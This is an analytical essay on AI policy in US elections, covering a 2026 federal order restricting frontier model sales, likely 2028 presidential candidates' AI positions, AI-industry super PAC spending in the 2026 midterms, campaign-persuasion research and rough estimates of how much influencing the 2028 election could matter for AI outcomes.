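The White House is right about the text of the order, but its description of how the administration has behaved is much harder to defend. For 18 days Anthropic could not sell its two best models to the public, and it regained permission by making promises about its future models, which is close to licensing. The evidence that OpenAI faced something similar is weaker, because the company said only that it had complied with a request. The Center for American Progress infers that OpenAI complied partly because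 of what had happened to Anthropic. This seems likely, but OpenAI could also have accepted a two-week delay to stay on good terms with a large customer.

The system may not survive a determined lawsuit. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter, one on emerging technologies and the other on military-intelligence uses. Both concern exports, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that using a model online is one, because the user gets answers but never receives the model's weights or code. The department's earlier guidance treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The government could reply that foreign companies copy a model by training their own on its answers, but the rules don't usually treat a possible route to copying as an export. One small company sued on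 23 June. The developers have more reason to negotiate, and several signed further voluntary commitments at the White House in September.

### Where the likely candidates stand

AI policy covers at least two subjects that politicians often conflate. One is AI's effect on jobs, electricity bills, children and neighborhoods. The other is whether people could lose control of very capable systems or use them to cause a catastrophe. A candidate can be hostile to data centers and indifferent to loss of control, or the reverse. This table gives the best-known statements and acts of eight likely candidates on each subject. A dash means that those statements and acts don't address it.

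| Candidate | Jobs, data centers and everyday harms | Loss of control and catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| JD Vance (R) | Said AI will "never replace human beings" and expects it to make workers more productive (2025) | Said that companies' calls for oversight felt like a "Trojan horse" (2026) |
| Marco Rubio (R) | Warned of deepfakes that could disrupt elections (2018) | — |
| Ron DeSantis (R) | Proposed limits on chatbots for children and powers for towns to refuse large data centers (2025) | Rejects the idea that machines should supplant people |
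| Gavin Newsom (D) | Vetoed limits on firing workers by algorithm and a rule on reporting data centers' water use (2025) | Vetoed a safety-testing bill (2024), then signed a transparency law (2025) and bills on safety and audits (2026) |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (D) | Wants to halt data center construction until strong rules exist (2026) | — |
| Jon Ossoff (D) | Voted to let states keep regulating AI (2025) | Asked OpenAI's chief executive which capabilities should require a license (2023) |
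| Kamala Harris (D) | Said losing health coverage to a faulty algorithm can be "existential" for a patient (2023) | Warned in the same speech of AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons (2023) |
| Pete Buttigieg (D) | Wrote that the country was underreacting to AI's economic effects (2025) | Said AI "of course" threatens humanity and called for federal regulation (2026) |

Vance's position has been the most consistent of the Republicans'. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) traces it from a February 2025 speech in Paris, where he warned European leaders against heavy regulation, to his suspicion of the companies that asked for oversight in September 2026. Vance thinks large developers want rules that smaller competitors can't afford, and that restrictions would help China. Because he distrusts those developers, a Vance administration might be willing to discipline a company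 even if it disliked regulation in general. In a May 2025 interview with *The New York Times*, he said he had read *AI 2027* and worried that China would carry on if America paused. This worry is a reason to oppose a unilateral pause, but not an agreement that binds both countries.

DeSantis disagrees with Vance about who should make the rules, and has defended states' right to regulate AI against Trump's attempt to override them. Rubio's record comes mostly from the Senate, where he also pressed for tighter limits on selling American chips to the Chinese company Huawei. That record suggests he would take chip controls seriously as president, but gives little indication of what he would do about an American company's dangerous model.

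Democrats began to speak about catastrophe much more often in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Within a day, at least 22 elected politicians, all but three of them Democrats, had responded by calling for regulation. *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026) describes several of them as having to catch up. Buttigieg went on national television the following Sunday to call for federal regulation like that of nuclear energy or aviation. Representative Ro Khanna, another possible candidate, went further and proposed criminal penalties for releasing a model without certification.

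A statement made in the week of a scandal shows that a politician knows what their party's voters want to hear. It is weaker evidence of what they would give up for safety, such as economic growth or a donor's support. Buttigieg had at least been writing about AI's economic effects a year earlier, when fewer people were asking about AI.

Votes would be better evidence, but there are few of them. Of the eight, only Ossoff and Ocasio-Cortez now sit in Congress. In July 2025 Ossoff voted to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill, but so did 98 other senators. Ocasio-Cortez voted against the House version of the bill, which contained the ban, along with every other Democrat who voted, but they had many other reasons to oppose it.

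Newsom's record as governor of California is the most informative because he had to sign or veto AI bills. In 2024 he vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down. A year later he signed a milder law that requires them to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The day after Coxon resigned, he signed two more bills, one of them on independent assessments and audits. He may have become more worried, the later bills may have been better drafted, or he may have been preparing for a Democratic primary. His record suggests that as president he would sign moderate safety laws passed by Congress, but it doesn't show that he would impose costly limits without Congress.

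Positions on data centers could also unintentionally affect the risk of losing control of AI. If Ocasio-Cortez's proposed halt became law, it would limit the computing power available for training. But a promise to lower electricity bills could instead lead a president to let developers build their own power stations, and training would continue as fast as before.

### Do politicians do what they say?

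Political scientists have found that politicians keep more of their promises than most voters think. Pétry and Collette (2009), in *Measuring How Political Parties Keep Their Promises*, reviewed studies from North America and Europe and found that parties fulfilled 67% of their promises on average. Thomson, Royed, Naurin and colleagues (2017), in *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, compared more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries and found that parties that governed alone kept more of their pledges than parties that shared power in a coalition.

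Congress can refuse to pass what an American president promised. *Testing the Mandate Model in Britain and the United States* (Royed, 1996) found that Margaret Thatcher's government carried out more of its pledges than Ronald Reagan's. Presidents also differ in how many promises they keep. The fact-checking site PolitiFact judged that Barack Obama kept just under half of his campaign promises and reached a compromise on about another quarter, while Donald Trump broke more than half of his in his first term.

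These figures are only a rough guide to promises about AI. The researchers counted specific pledges that someone can check, such as raising a benefit or repealing a tax. Few of the positions in the table are that specific. "Regulate AI like aviation" could mean anything from a new agency with power over training to a reporting form. Presidents are also more likely to keep promises that need only their signature than those that need 60 votes in the Senate, where a minority can block most bills.

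Trump made a specific campaign promise on AI, to repeal Biden's AI order, and kept it on his first day back in office. His administration then turned the government's AI Safety Institute into a center for standards and innovation. Political scientists scoring his AI pledges in early 2026 would have found him very predictable. By June, however, the same administration had created the first federal review framework for frontier models (Liu 2026, *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*) and had taken two models away from the public. The Center for American Progress considers Biden's requirements small by comparison.

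The promise concerned an existing order, so it was a poor guide to later decisions about a model that did not exist yet. Promises are likely to be poor guides to critical decisions on AI more often than to decisions on taxes or health care. A candidate who sets out an AI policy in spring 2027 will be discussing models that may be several generations old by January 2029.

A candidate's statements may still reveal habits that last longer than a policy. Just Security describes the June order as a continuation of how Trump governs, through personal discretion and deals with large companies, with as little court review as possible. On this view, someone who had paid less attention to Trump's promises about AI and more to how he treated universities and law firms would have been less surprised by the events of 2026. Applying the same approach to 2028 would mean looking at whom each candidate appoints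 and how the candidate behaves when a court or a donor objects.

### Would events push any president the same way?

Who is president may matter less than either party thinks. Mythos would have been just as good at hacking under President Harris, and her officials would also have wanted to see it before foreign intelligence services did. The Center for American Progress, which has no wish to excuse Trump, concedes that another administration might have taken similar action against the model. Biden and Trump both restricted chip exports because of China, and both used the Defense Production Act well beyond its original purpose.

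The companies constrain presidents too. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how a few telephone calls in May were enough to stop an order that no longer included any mandatory powers. Any president will depend on a handful of firms for the models that the armed forces and intelligence agencies use, and for expert advice on what those models can do. A president who restricts these firms will be told that China is about to overtake the United States, and will find it hard to know whether that is true.

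This argument is strongest on whether a government will act at all, since almost any president will do something after a frightening demonstration. It is weaker on what the president will do, because the same pressures have produced very different policies. Biden's administration responded to Chinese competition with a rule that capped chip exports country by country and would have controlled the weights of advanced models. Trump's administration faced the same competition but withdrew the rule in May 2025, saying it stifled innovation. The withdrawal removed the most obvious legal basis for restrictions the administration wanted a year later, so it had to rely on the doubtful theory that online access is an export.

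The calls in May also fit the opposite view, that much depends on who is president. They worked because this president takes calls from technology executives and changes his mind. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) attributes the chaos to the administration's contradictory impulses and its openness to outside interests. A president with a settled view might have signed the 90-day version, or never drafted an order. Rivalry with China also did not require excluding Anthropic from Pentagon work, and doing so deprived the armed forces of one of the country's best models.

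The choice of president matters to the extent that the candidates would act differently in the same circumstances, and their actions usually differ less than their speeches. Suppose one candidate promises to limit the use of AI to build AI and has a 67% chance of delivering, the average for pledges. If the opponent makes no such promise and would never adopt the limit, the election changes its chances by 67 points. If a serious accident would lead the opponent to adopt it half the time, the difference is only 17 points. These numbers are illustrative, and a limit adopted only after an accident may come too late.

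Who is president probably matters least for decisions that need a statute, because a president has to bargain with Congress and any law is likely to be a compromise. It matters more for emergency orders such as the June letter, which a few officials can write in secret within days. It may matter most for an agreement with China. Congress can refuse to fund an agreement and companies can lobby against it, but neither can negotiate one, and a president who doesn't want one can decline to open talks.

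## Can campaigning and money over AI change who is elected?

Even if a great deal depends on who is president, people who care about AI can act on that only if campaigning changes who wins. Political scientists have run many experiments on this, typically comparing the votes of a random group that a campaign mailed, called or visited with those of a group it left alone. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones and concluded that the best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections is zero.

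### What moves votes

The effect depends on the kind of election and how early voters are contacted. The table gives Kalla and Broockman's averages. The last two columns convert each average into a price, assuming one contact costs $2. That figure is only illustrative, since a letter costs less and a doorstep conversation costs much more.

| Election and timing | Effect in percentage points (95% interval) | Contacts per converted voter | Cost per converted voter |
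|---|---|---|---|
| General election, last two months | 0.13 (−0.29 to 0.55) | about 800 | $1,600 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 (−0.20 to 4.45) | 47 | $94, if the effect lasted |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 (−2.52 to 1.35) | no gain | no gain |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 (1.44 to 5.03) | 31 | $62 |
| Primary | 4.51 (−1.40 to 10.42) | 22 | $44 |

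On the most optimistic reading of the first row, converting one voter takes 175 contacts and costs $350. The primary figure is less reliable than it looks, because its interval includes zero and a few small studies with very large estimates pull the average up. The two most precise primary studies found effects of 0.4 percentage points for automated calls and 1.4 points for mail. At 1.4 points, a converted voter costs about $143.

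Kalla and Broockman explain the pattern by party labels. In a general election, most voters can choose well enough by their own standards from the party name alone, and few hold views that would pull them toward the other side. By the last weeks, they have also heard from the news whatever they care to remember. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, and a ballot measure has no party at all, so voters need other information that a campaign can supply. This also applies to contests that get little coverage. In the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, canvassers from Working America, a group with ties to labor unions, raised support for Jim Kenney by 11 points, measured a week after their visits, and most of the gain lasted.

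In exceptional cases, campaigns have changed votes in general elections when the opponent held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign worked hard to find the voters who would mind. Working America ran experiments early in the 2016 race to learn which groups responded, then sent its canvassers to those groups. Kalla and Broockman reported in a summary for practitioners that this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than ordinary targeting in one state. A candidate who welcomes data centers may now hold such a position. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building a data center in their area.

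Campaigns can also raise turnout, and face-to-face conversations seem to raise it most. Converting a voter changes the margin by two, because one candidate gains a vote and the other loses one, while bringing out a supporter who would have stayed home changes it by one. On the figures in the first row, turnout work therefore changes the margin more than persuasion does if it brings out more than one extra supporter for every 400 contacts. A party can manage this because it knows roughly who its supporters are. It is harder for a campaign about AI, because people who worry about AI vote for both parties and the campaign might bring out people who vote for the other candidate.

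These experiments measure the effect of an additional letter or visit, not the effect of a candidate changing position or an issue dominating the news. They also provide little evidence on television ads, on which super PACs spend heavily. The only two television studies from the last two months of a general election estimated effects of −0.39 and 1.22 points, both with wide margins of error.

### The money in 2026

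The midterms were the first large test of AI money. Most of it came through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The two main networks each had one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state AI laws. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman together gave another $25 million. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes its stated mission, which is to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI.

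Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit arm of Public First, which wants binding rules for frontier developers. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic stipulated that its donations could not go to elections. The donations can still increase campaign spending, because a nonprofit that gets money for other work can spend more of its remaining income on campaigns. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found that the nonprofit had passed nearly $10 million to an allied super PAC in one reporting period.

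Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, campaigned against candidates they considered too close to the AI industry. Their money came from tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors.

By Gage's count, AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million for or against candidates for Congress, with $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that favor regulation. Another tracker puts the total at $79 million across 68 seats. The industry had raised far more than it spent this way. By April, Leading the Future and its affiliates had announced more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The totals omit state races, such as the election for governor of Florida, where Leading the Future funded a group that supported the Republican Byron Donalds.

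Most of the spending came early. Sledge found that the two main networks put $50.7 million into primaries, and that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Judging by the experiments, primaries were the sensible place to spend. But the networks seem to have pulled back afterwards because they had realized how unpopular AI had become, as observers told Sledge, and money from an unpopular industry can hurt the candidate it is meant to help.

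### Alex Bores and Darline Graham

Sledge traced $21.3 million of the primary money to one contest, the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator and former engineer at the data company Palantir who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for frontier models. Leading the Future had promised the previous November to stop him. *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly higher total than Sledge, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

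Leading the Future kept Bores, a co-author of a state AI law, out of Congress, though the seat went to someone with similar stated views on AI. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, said that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, implying that the attacks made Bores famous. Calvin told Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* that the network had entered the race as "a genuinely frightening force" but no longer frightened politicians much by the end. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, was less impressed by Public First, which was on the other side. He told Fortune (2026) that its backers had wanted to be able to say they had elected a vocal champion of AI regulation, but that it was too early to call any of the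 strategies a complete success or failure.

A rise from single digits to second place fits Calvin's account, but $15 million of supportive advertising could also have produced it, and so could voters gradually learning who was running, as happens in any campaign. The polls did not settle which explanation was right. Earlier in the race, when the super PACs had spent $2.55 million, both sides gave their own polling to Transformer for *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*. The results differed starkly, and each side said its money was making a difference.

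Leading the Future spent more on the Senate race in South Carolina than on any other competitive general election. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", won. Public First described the night's results as a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. Leading the Future said that it had always planned to work over several elections and that "2028 will show who actually cares".

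The experiments suggest that the money would have mattered only if the race had been extremely close. At $2 a contact and one converted voter per 800 contacts, $4.8 million buys about 3,000 votes, in a state where more than a million people vote in a Senate election. The nickname may have lost Graham more votes than that, but a more ordinary explanation is that Andrews was a Democrat in an excellent year for Democrats. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that the party won control of Congress.

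### Why a win rate does not show an effect

Gage names 13 candidates whom one of the two main networks backed in the general election. The list leaves out most of Leading the Future's safe seats.

| Network | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 won, 0 lost | 0 won, 3 lost |
| Public First | 4 won, 0 lost | 1 won, 4 lost |

A candidate's party alone would have been enough to predict 12 of the 13 results, and was a much better guide than which network paid for the ads. In Florida's 25th district, the networks backed opposite sides, and the Democrat won with Leading the Future's help.

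The smaller groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, saw every candidate they opposed in the general election lose. Gage scores this as 11 for 11, but both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the count covers ten people. Nine were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. His loss is harder to attribute to the national mood, but a single race cannot show that the ads caused it.

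A super PAC can get a high win rate by backing candidates who are already likely to win. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry super PAC that the AI networks took as a model, claimed a success rate of about 92%. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favorite and ten of the 18 competitive ones, and that about half of its money went to losing candidates. Fairshake had taken credit for Sherrod Brown's defeat in the 2024 Ohio Senate race, but Brown won in 2026 even though the industry spent $64 million to keep him out. Either the money had become less effective in two years, or it had contributed less to his 2024 defeat than Fairshake claimed.

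Leaving out safe seats makes a group's win rate a better measure of its influence, but still not a reliable one. White's tracker, *Election results*, counts a race as competitive if forecasters rated it a toss-up or leaning to one side. Those ratings rely on polls, and Yglesias (2026), in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*, points out that the country was slightly over four points more Democratic than the public information had suggested. Many of the year's toss-ups were therefore never evenly matched, and a group that backed Democrats in them would appear successful even if its ads had no effect.

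Randomizing districts would be a fair test but an imprecise one. Suppose a super PAC picked 40 similar districts and advertised in 20 of them at random. If other factors gave the districts' results a standard deviation of four points, the comparison would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, far too large to detect a half-point effect. A better design would randomize voters or precincts within each race, as Kalla and Broockman's experiments did. If any of the AI networks ran such a test in 2026, it hasn't published the result.

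Money can also influence politicians without changing who wins. White thinks that much of the crypto industry's leverage in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of its super PACs. A state legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores might decide not to sponsor an AI bill, and no one would know. This fear fades when the threats stop working, and that may be the most important result of Leading the Future's losses.

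### How many voters cared about AI?

Just before the election, the two sides disagreed about whether AI was an issue at all, and each could cite a poll. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites an October New York Times/Siena poll that asked people to name, in their own words, the most important issue for their vote. Fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centers. But in a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 42% rated limiting data centers as very important or most important.

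Most of this gap probably comes from differences between the questions. People who have to name one issue leave out the rest. A voter who cares most about the cost of living and blames a new data center for a higher electricity bill would tell the Times "prices" and not be counted in its AI figure. The same voter would tell Ipsos that limiting data centers is very important. The Ipsos question also reminds people of a subject they might not have thought of, and lets them call any number of other things very important. And the 42% combines two answers, so it does not show how many people put data centers first.

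In an NBC exit poll, an even higher share of voters, 56%, called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, note that even more people said the same of government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. Since each of these issues got well over half, most voters must have named several major factors.

None of these polls can show how many votes AI changed, because a lifelong Democrat may sincerely call AI a major factor and still have voted as always. But a small group of voters can decide a close race. If 0.4% of voters switched from one candidate to the other over AI, the margin would move by 0.8 points. The low number in the Times poll is therefore good evidence that AI did not drive the national result, but AI could still have made a difference in some races.

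Voters were much clearer when they could vote on data centers directly. There were 41 local measures in ten states, almost 20 of them in Ohio. The industry lost 40 and won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, and voters in Perry, Ohio, put financial and operating limits on developers who want tax breaks, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026).

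A ballot measure has no party label or competing issues, so these results show what people think of data centers but not how much weight they would give that opinion when choosing between two candidates. The places that voted were also not typical, since residents usually get a measure onto the ballot because a project has already annoyed them. Still, 40 out of 41 is hard to explain by selection alone, especially alongside the Gallup figure of 70%.

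For anyone mainly worried about catastrophe, the harder problem is that the votes, including Edgewater's, were about electricity bills, water and noise, not whether AI companies should use AI to build better AI. A developer can answer these local objections to a data center by building it in another town.

Politicians can ignore a large majority if few of its members will punish them for it, as gun laws show. Gioino (2026), in *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*, cites surveys in which 56% to 58% of Americans want stricter gun laws and close to 90% support measures such as background checks, yet Congress rarely acts. An Annenberg survey found that 65% think the government has done too little to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans, which is roughly the level of support stricter gun laws have had for years.

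### Was 2026 a good rehearsal?

In *2028 should not be AI safety's first foray into politics* (March 2025), Jesse Richardson argued that political support for AI safety should be seriously tested before it has to be relied on. Richardson saw the 2026 midterms as practice in finding supporters and messages, and counted California's vetoed 2024 safety bill as a good start. Richardson also liked the idea of a presidential candidate running in 2028 on preventing AI from killing everyone, ideally alongside congressional candidates from both parties, but did not expect this to succeed. Nor was Richardson confident that electoral work should come before other AI safety work.

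The midterms did show activists that support for regulation is wide and reaches into both parties. Activists can also find allies, since 55 organizations joined the coalition behind the RAISE Act. Their opponents were willing to spend $8 million to stop one legislator, but were less willing to fight openly once AI money became an embarrassment. The Bores race also showed that a candidate can lose to a rival who adopts the same position, which activists might not have expected. Such a loss disappoints the candidate and the donors who spent $15 million, but it hardly hurts the cause.

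They learned much less about persuasion. An NBC News report early in the year found that the two main networks' ads were seldom about AI. An ad about immigration or health care may help a friendly candidate, but its sponsor learns nothing from it about which arguments on AI work. Democrats did run anti-tech or anti-data-center ads in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races. Those ads mostly appeared in a Democratic wave, without control groups, so it is unclear whether they gained votes or only reflected how voters already felt. Voters heard little about loss of control. Coxon's resignation put that subject in the news only eight weeks before the election, too late for most campaigns to build on it.

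Richardson was right that 2028 should not be the first attempt. The 2026 campaign was a real attempt, but it was better practice in raising money than in strategy. Special elections, local ballot measures and the off-year state elections of 2027 offer another chance to practice, in contests where party labels are weaker or voters know less. A group could test several messages about AI on random sets of voters in those contests, as Working America did with its own scripts. By early 2028 it would know more than anyone learned from the $72 million spent in 2026. The test should measure votes near election day, because early effects often disappear.

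### Will AI be the main issue of 2028?

McGuire predicts that campaigning and money over AI will change who is elected. Part of the evidence is that 46% of voters have negative feelings about AI and 26% have positive ones. So far, though, fewer than 0.5% of respondents to the Times/Siena poll's open question have named AI as their top concern. To lead a question like that in 2028, AI would have to be named more often than the cost of living.

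A wave of layoffs or a serious accident could make AI the top issue for voters in 2028, and two years is a long time at the present pace of AI progress. But someone who had lost a job to AI might well still name "jobs" or "the economy" as their top issue. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, think something like this already happened in 2026, when AI touched voters' worries about the economy, corruption and a government that serves the wealthy. McGuire is more likely to be right that AI will shape the arguments of 2028 than that voters will name it as their top issue.

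An issue can also decide a vote only if the candidates differ on it. Spicer (2026), in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, urges Republicans to win the issue back by writing Trump's September accord with the AI companies into law. If they did, and Democrats also ran on safety, voters could care a great deal about AI and still have little reason to prefer either party because of it. The primaries would then matter more, because candidates who differ on AI would still compete there.

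The candidates are at least preparing. In September Bores told Gioino that seven major presidential candidates had been in touch with him since the June primary, as had 16 members of Congress in the few days since Coxon's resignation. All of them were Democrats.

Bores has founded a nonprofit, Who Decides, which had raised $10 million by September and aims to raise another $20 million in 2027. It plans to work through existing organizations in 11 battleground states and does not spend on candidates. Leading the Future has just over $20 million left and says it will return, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. If Who Decides meets its target, these sums will total about $50 million, compared with the more than $40 million that outside groups spent on the Bores primary alone.

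Wealthy donors can add to that quickly, so the present total is a poor guide to how much they will spend by November 2028. Judging by the experiments, even a very large sum would probably convert few voters in the general election. The primaries are more promising, but a presidential primary gets far more news coverage than a race for mayor of Philadelphia, and primary voters who have already watched five debates may be nearly as hard to persuade as general-election voters.

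## How much weight should a single election get?

A rough estimate of what an effort to influence an election would achieve comes from multiplying four numbers:

- **Timing:** the chance that critical decisions fall while the winner holds office. If they stretch over several terms, this is the expected share that falls in the winner's.
- **Control:** the share of those decisions that the office settles, as opposed to Congress, the companies, the states or foreign governments.
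- **Difference:** how much likelier the transition to advanced AI would be to go well under one plausible winner than under another, if that office settled everything.
- **Influence:** how far the effort raises the better candidate's chance of winning.

For the 2028 presidential election, suppose timing is 40%, control is 50%, the difference is four percentage points, and the effort raises the better candidate's chance of winning by 0.1 percentage points. The effort then raises the chance that the transition goes well by 0.40 × 0.5 × 0.04 × 0.001 = 0.000008, or 8 in a million.

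These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. A four-point difference could arise if the election caused a 17-point change in the chance of a limit on AI that builds AI, and that limit made a good transition 25 points more likely. The factors also affect each other. If AI advances very fast, control may be higher than one half, because a president can issue an emergency order in days, while Congress usually needs months to act.

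If "going well" means that humanity survives, eight chances in a million amount to 64,000 expected lives in a population of eight billion. This doesn't show that elections are the best use of the money, because other work on AI risk has the same stakes. A donor has to compare how many chances in a million each option buys for the same sum.

### What it costs to change the odds

Researchers have studied influence more than any other factor, usually by estimating how likely one vote is to decide an election. A vote decides a presidential election only if the voter's state is tied and the candidate who wins that state wins the Electoral College. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated both probabilities from forecasts made a week before the 2008 election. A vote in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire or Colorado, where it was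 most likely to matter, had about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election. The average across the country was 1 in 60 million.

Campaigners often imply much better odds by citing past margins, which overstate the chance that an extra vote will decide the next election. Joe Biden won in 2020 by 42,918 votes across Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin, which could suggest that each extra swing-state vote has something like a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding the next election. *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election* (Neyman, 2024) gives two reasons why this is too high. The next election may not be close, and even if it is, nobody knows in advance which states will decide it. In August 2016, a campaign following a good forecast would have sent volunteers to New Mexico, Nevada and New Hampshire, but Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin decided the election.

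Neyman used Nate Silver's 2024 forecast instead. In that model, an extra percentage point for Kamala Harris in Pennsylvania, or about 68,000 votes, raised her chance of winning the presidency by about two points. So one extra vote there had about a 1 in 3.4 million chance of deciding the election, and a vote in a typical swing state had about a 1 in 6 million chance. A week before the election, a reader estimated 1 in 874,000 for Pennsylvania by multiplying the chance of a tie there (1 in 306,000) by a 35% chance that the state would then be decisive. By then Neyman's estimate had also risen to about 1 in a million, because the race was still close and Pennsylvania still looked like the deciding state. But campaigners can't just wait for this information, because persuasion seems to be least effective in the last two months before an election.

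If one vote has a 1 in 3.4 million chance of deciding the election, raising a candidate's chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point takes 3,400 extra votes. At Neyman's best guess of $1,000 a vote, those would cost $3.4 million. The field experiments that Kalla and Broockman reviewed imply a similar figure, about $800 for each vote added to the margin at $2 a contact, though they are also consistent with no effect at all. Nobody knows yet where votes will matter in 2028, so the 2008 estimate of 1 in 10 million may be a better guide. At those odds, the same gain would take 10,000 votes and cost $10 million. On these figures, each one-in-a-million improvement in the transition costs between $425,000 and $1.25 million.

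### Why 2028 matters most at intermediate timelines

Changing the forecast changes only the timing factor, if the others stay fixed. The percentages below are again illustrative.

| Timelines | Decisions in Trump's term | Decisions in the 2029–2033 term | Later or never | Value of the 2028 effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much shorter | 65% | 25% | 10% | 5 in a million |
| Intermediate | 35% | 40% | 25% | 8 in a million |
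| Longer | 10% | 35% | 55% | 7 in a million |

If transformative AI arrives very soon, Donald Trump will make most of the decisions about it, and the winner of the 2028 election will inherit them. If it arrives in the 2040s, later presidents will make most of them. The 2028 election matters most if the decisions are most likely to fall between those two periods. People who call 2028 the decisive election because timelines are short therefore need to check how short, since beyond a certain point shorter timelines make that election less important.

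The value falls less if timelines are longer than if they are much shorter, because the president who takes office in 2029 could still write chip export rules or negotiate with China years before AGI. Counting only the chance that AGI arrives during the 2029–2033 term gives a much lower figure, about 3 in a million, based on an interpolation of Scott Alexander's forecast that puts 14% of the probability of AGI's arrival in that term.

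Even so, the three rows of the table differ by a factor of only 1.6. The difference between the candidates could easily be ten times smaller than four points, and the money might buy no votes. People who agree about everything except timelines should therefore reach fairly similar conclusions about the 2028 election, though they may disagree widely about how much attention Trump's administration deserves before then.

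### The case made in June 2024

In June 2024, when Biden was still the Democratic candidate, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that far more of its readers should work on the presidential election. The race was close, and the writer saw a decent chance that the government would make critical decisions about transformative AI between 2025 and 2028. The best-tested methods cost between a few hundred and several thousand dollars per net vote in a swing state. The writer thought good opportunities went unused because talented people avoid campaign jobs, which are temporary, demanding and badly paid. One such opportunity was getting more votes from Americans living abroad, who vote at about a tenth the rate of those at home. Readers who took up the work would lose less than half a year if it turned out to be a mistake.

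The argument about timing has held up well. In this presidential term the government has already excluded a leading developer from Pentagon work and taken two frontier models off the public market. The election was less close than the writer hoped. With 99% of Pennsylvania's votes counted, Trump led there by about 129,000, and Harris needed other states as well. A few thousand extra votes would not have changed the result, but that doesn't show that trying was a mistake, because nobody knew the margin in advance.

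The writer had weaker evidence on how the candidates differed, mainly that Biden had issued an executive order on AI and Trump had promised to repeal it. One commenter pointed out that Trump objected to the order over censorship, not safety, and had called AI "maybe the most dangerous thing out there". Biden had described climate change as the only existential threat. Trump did repeal the order, but his promise was a poor guide to what his administration did next.

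The claim that a mistake would waste only half a year also leaves out the effect on a group's reputation. A group that campaigns openly for one candidate will still be known for it when it asks the other for a meeting in January. Neyman, who wanted Harris to win and thought her AI policy would be much better, still ranked donations to her campaign below donations to organizations working directly on American AI governance.

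### The case for the 2028 primaries

In *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Seth Herd recommends electing a president, from either party, who is sincerely worried about AI. Such a president could slow development without waiting for Congress. Because the public already dislikes AI, Herd expects every nominee to sound cautious by autumn 2028, so the real choice would come in the primaries. Supporters therefore have until the end of 2027 to find or convince candidates.

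Herd bases the timing on forecasts that put much of the probability in the 2029–2033 term. The AI Futures Project's November forecast, published after the post, puts much more weight on Trump's term. A reader who accepts it should move toward the "much shorter" row of the table, where the primaries are less valuable but far from worthless.

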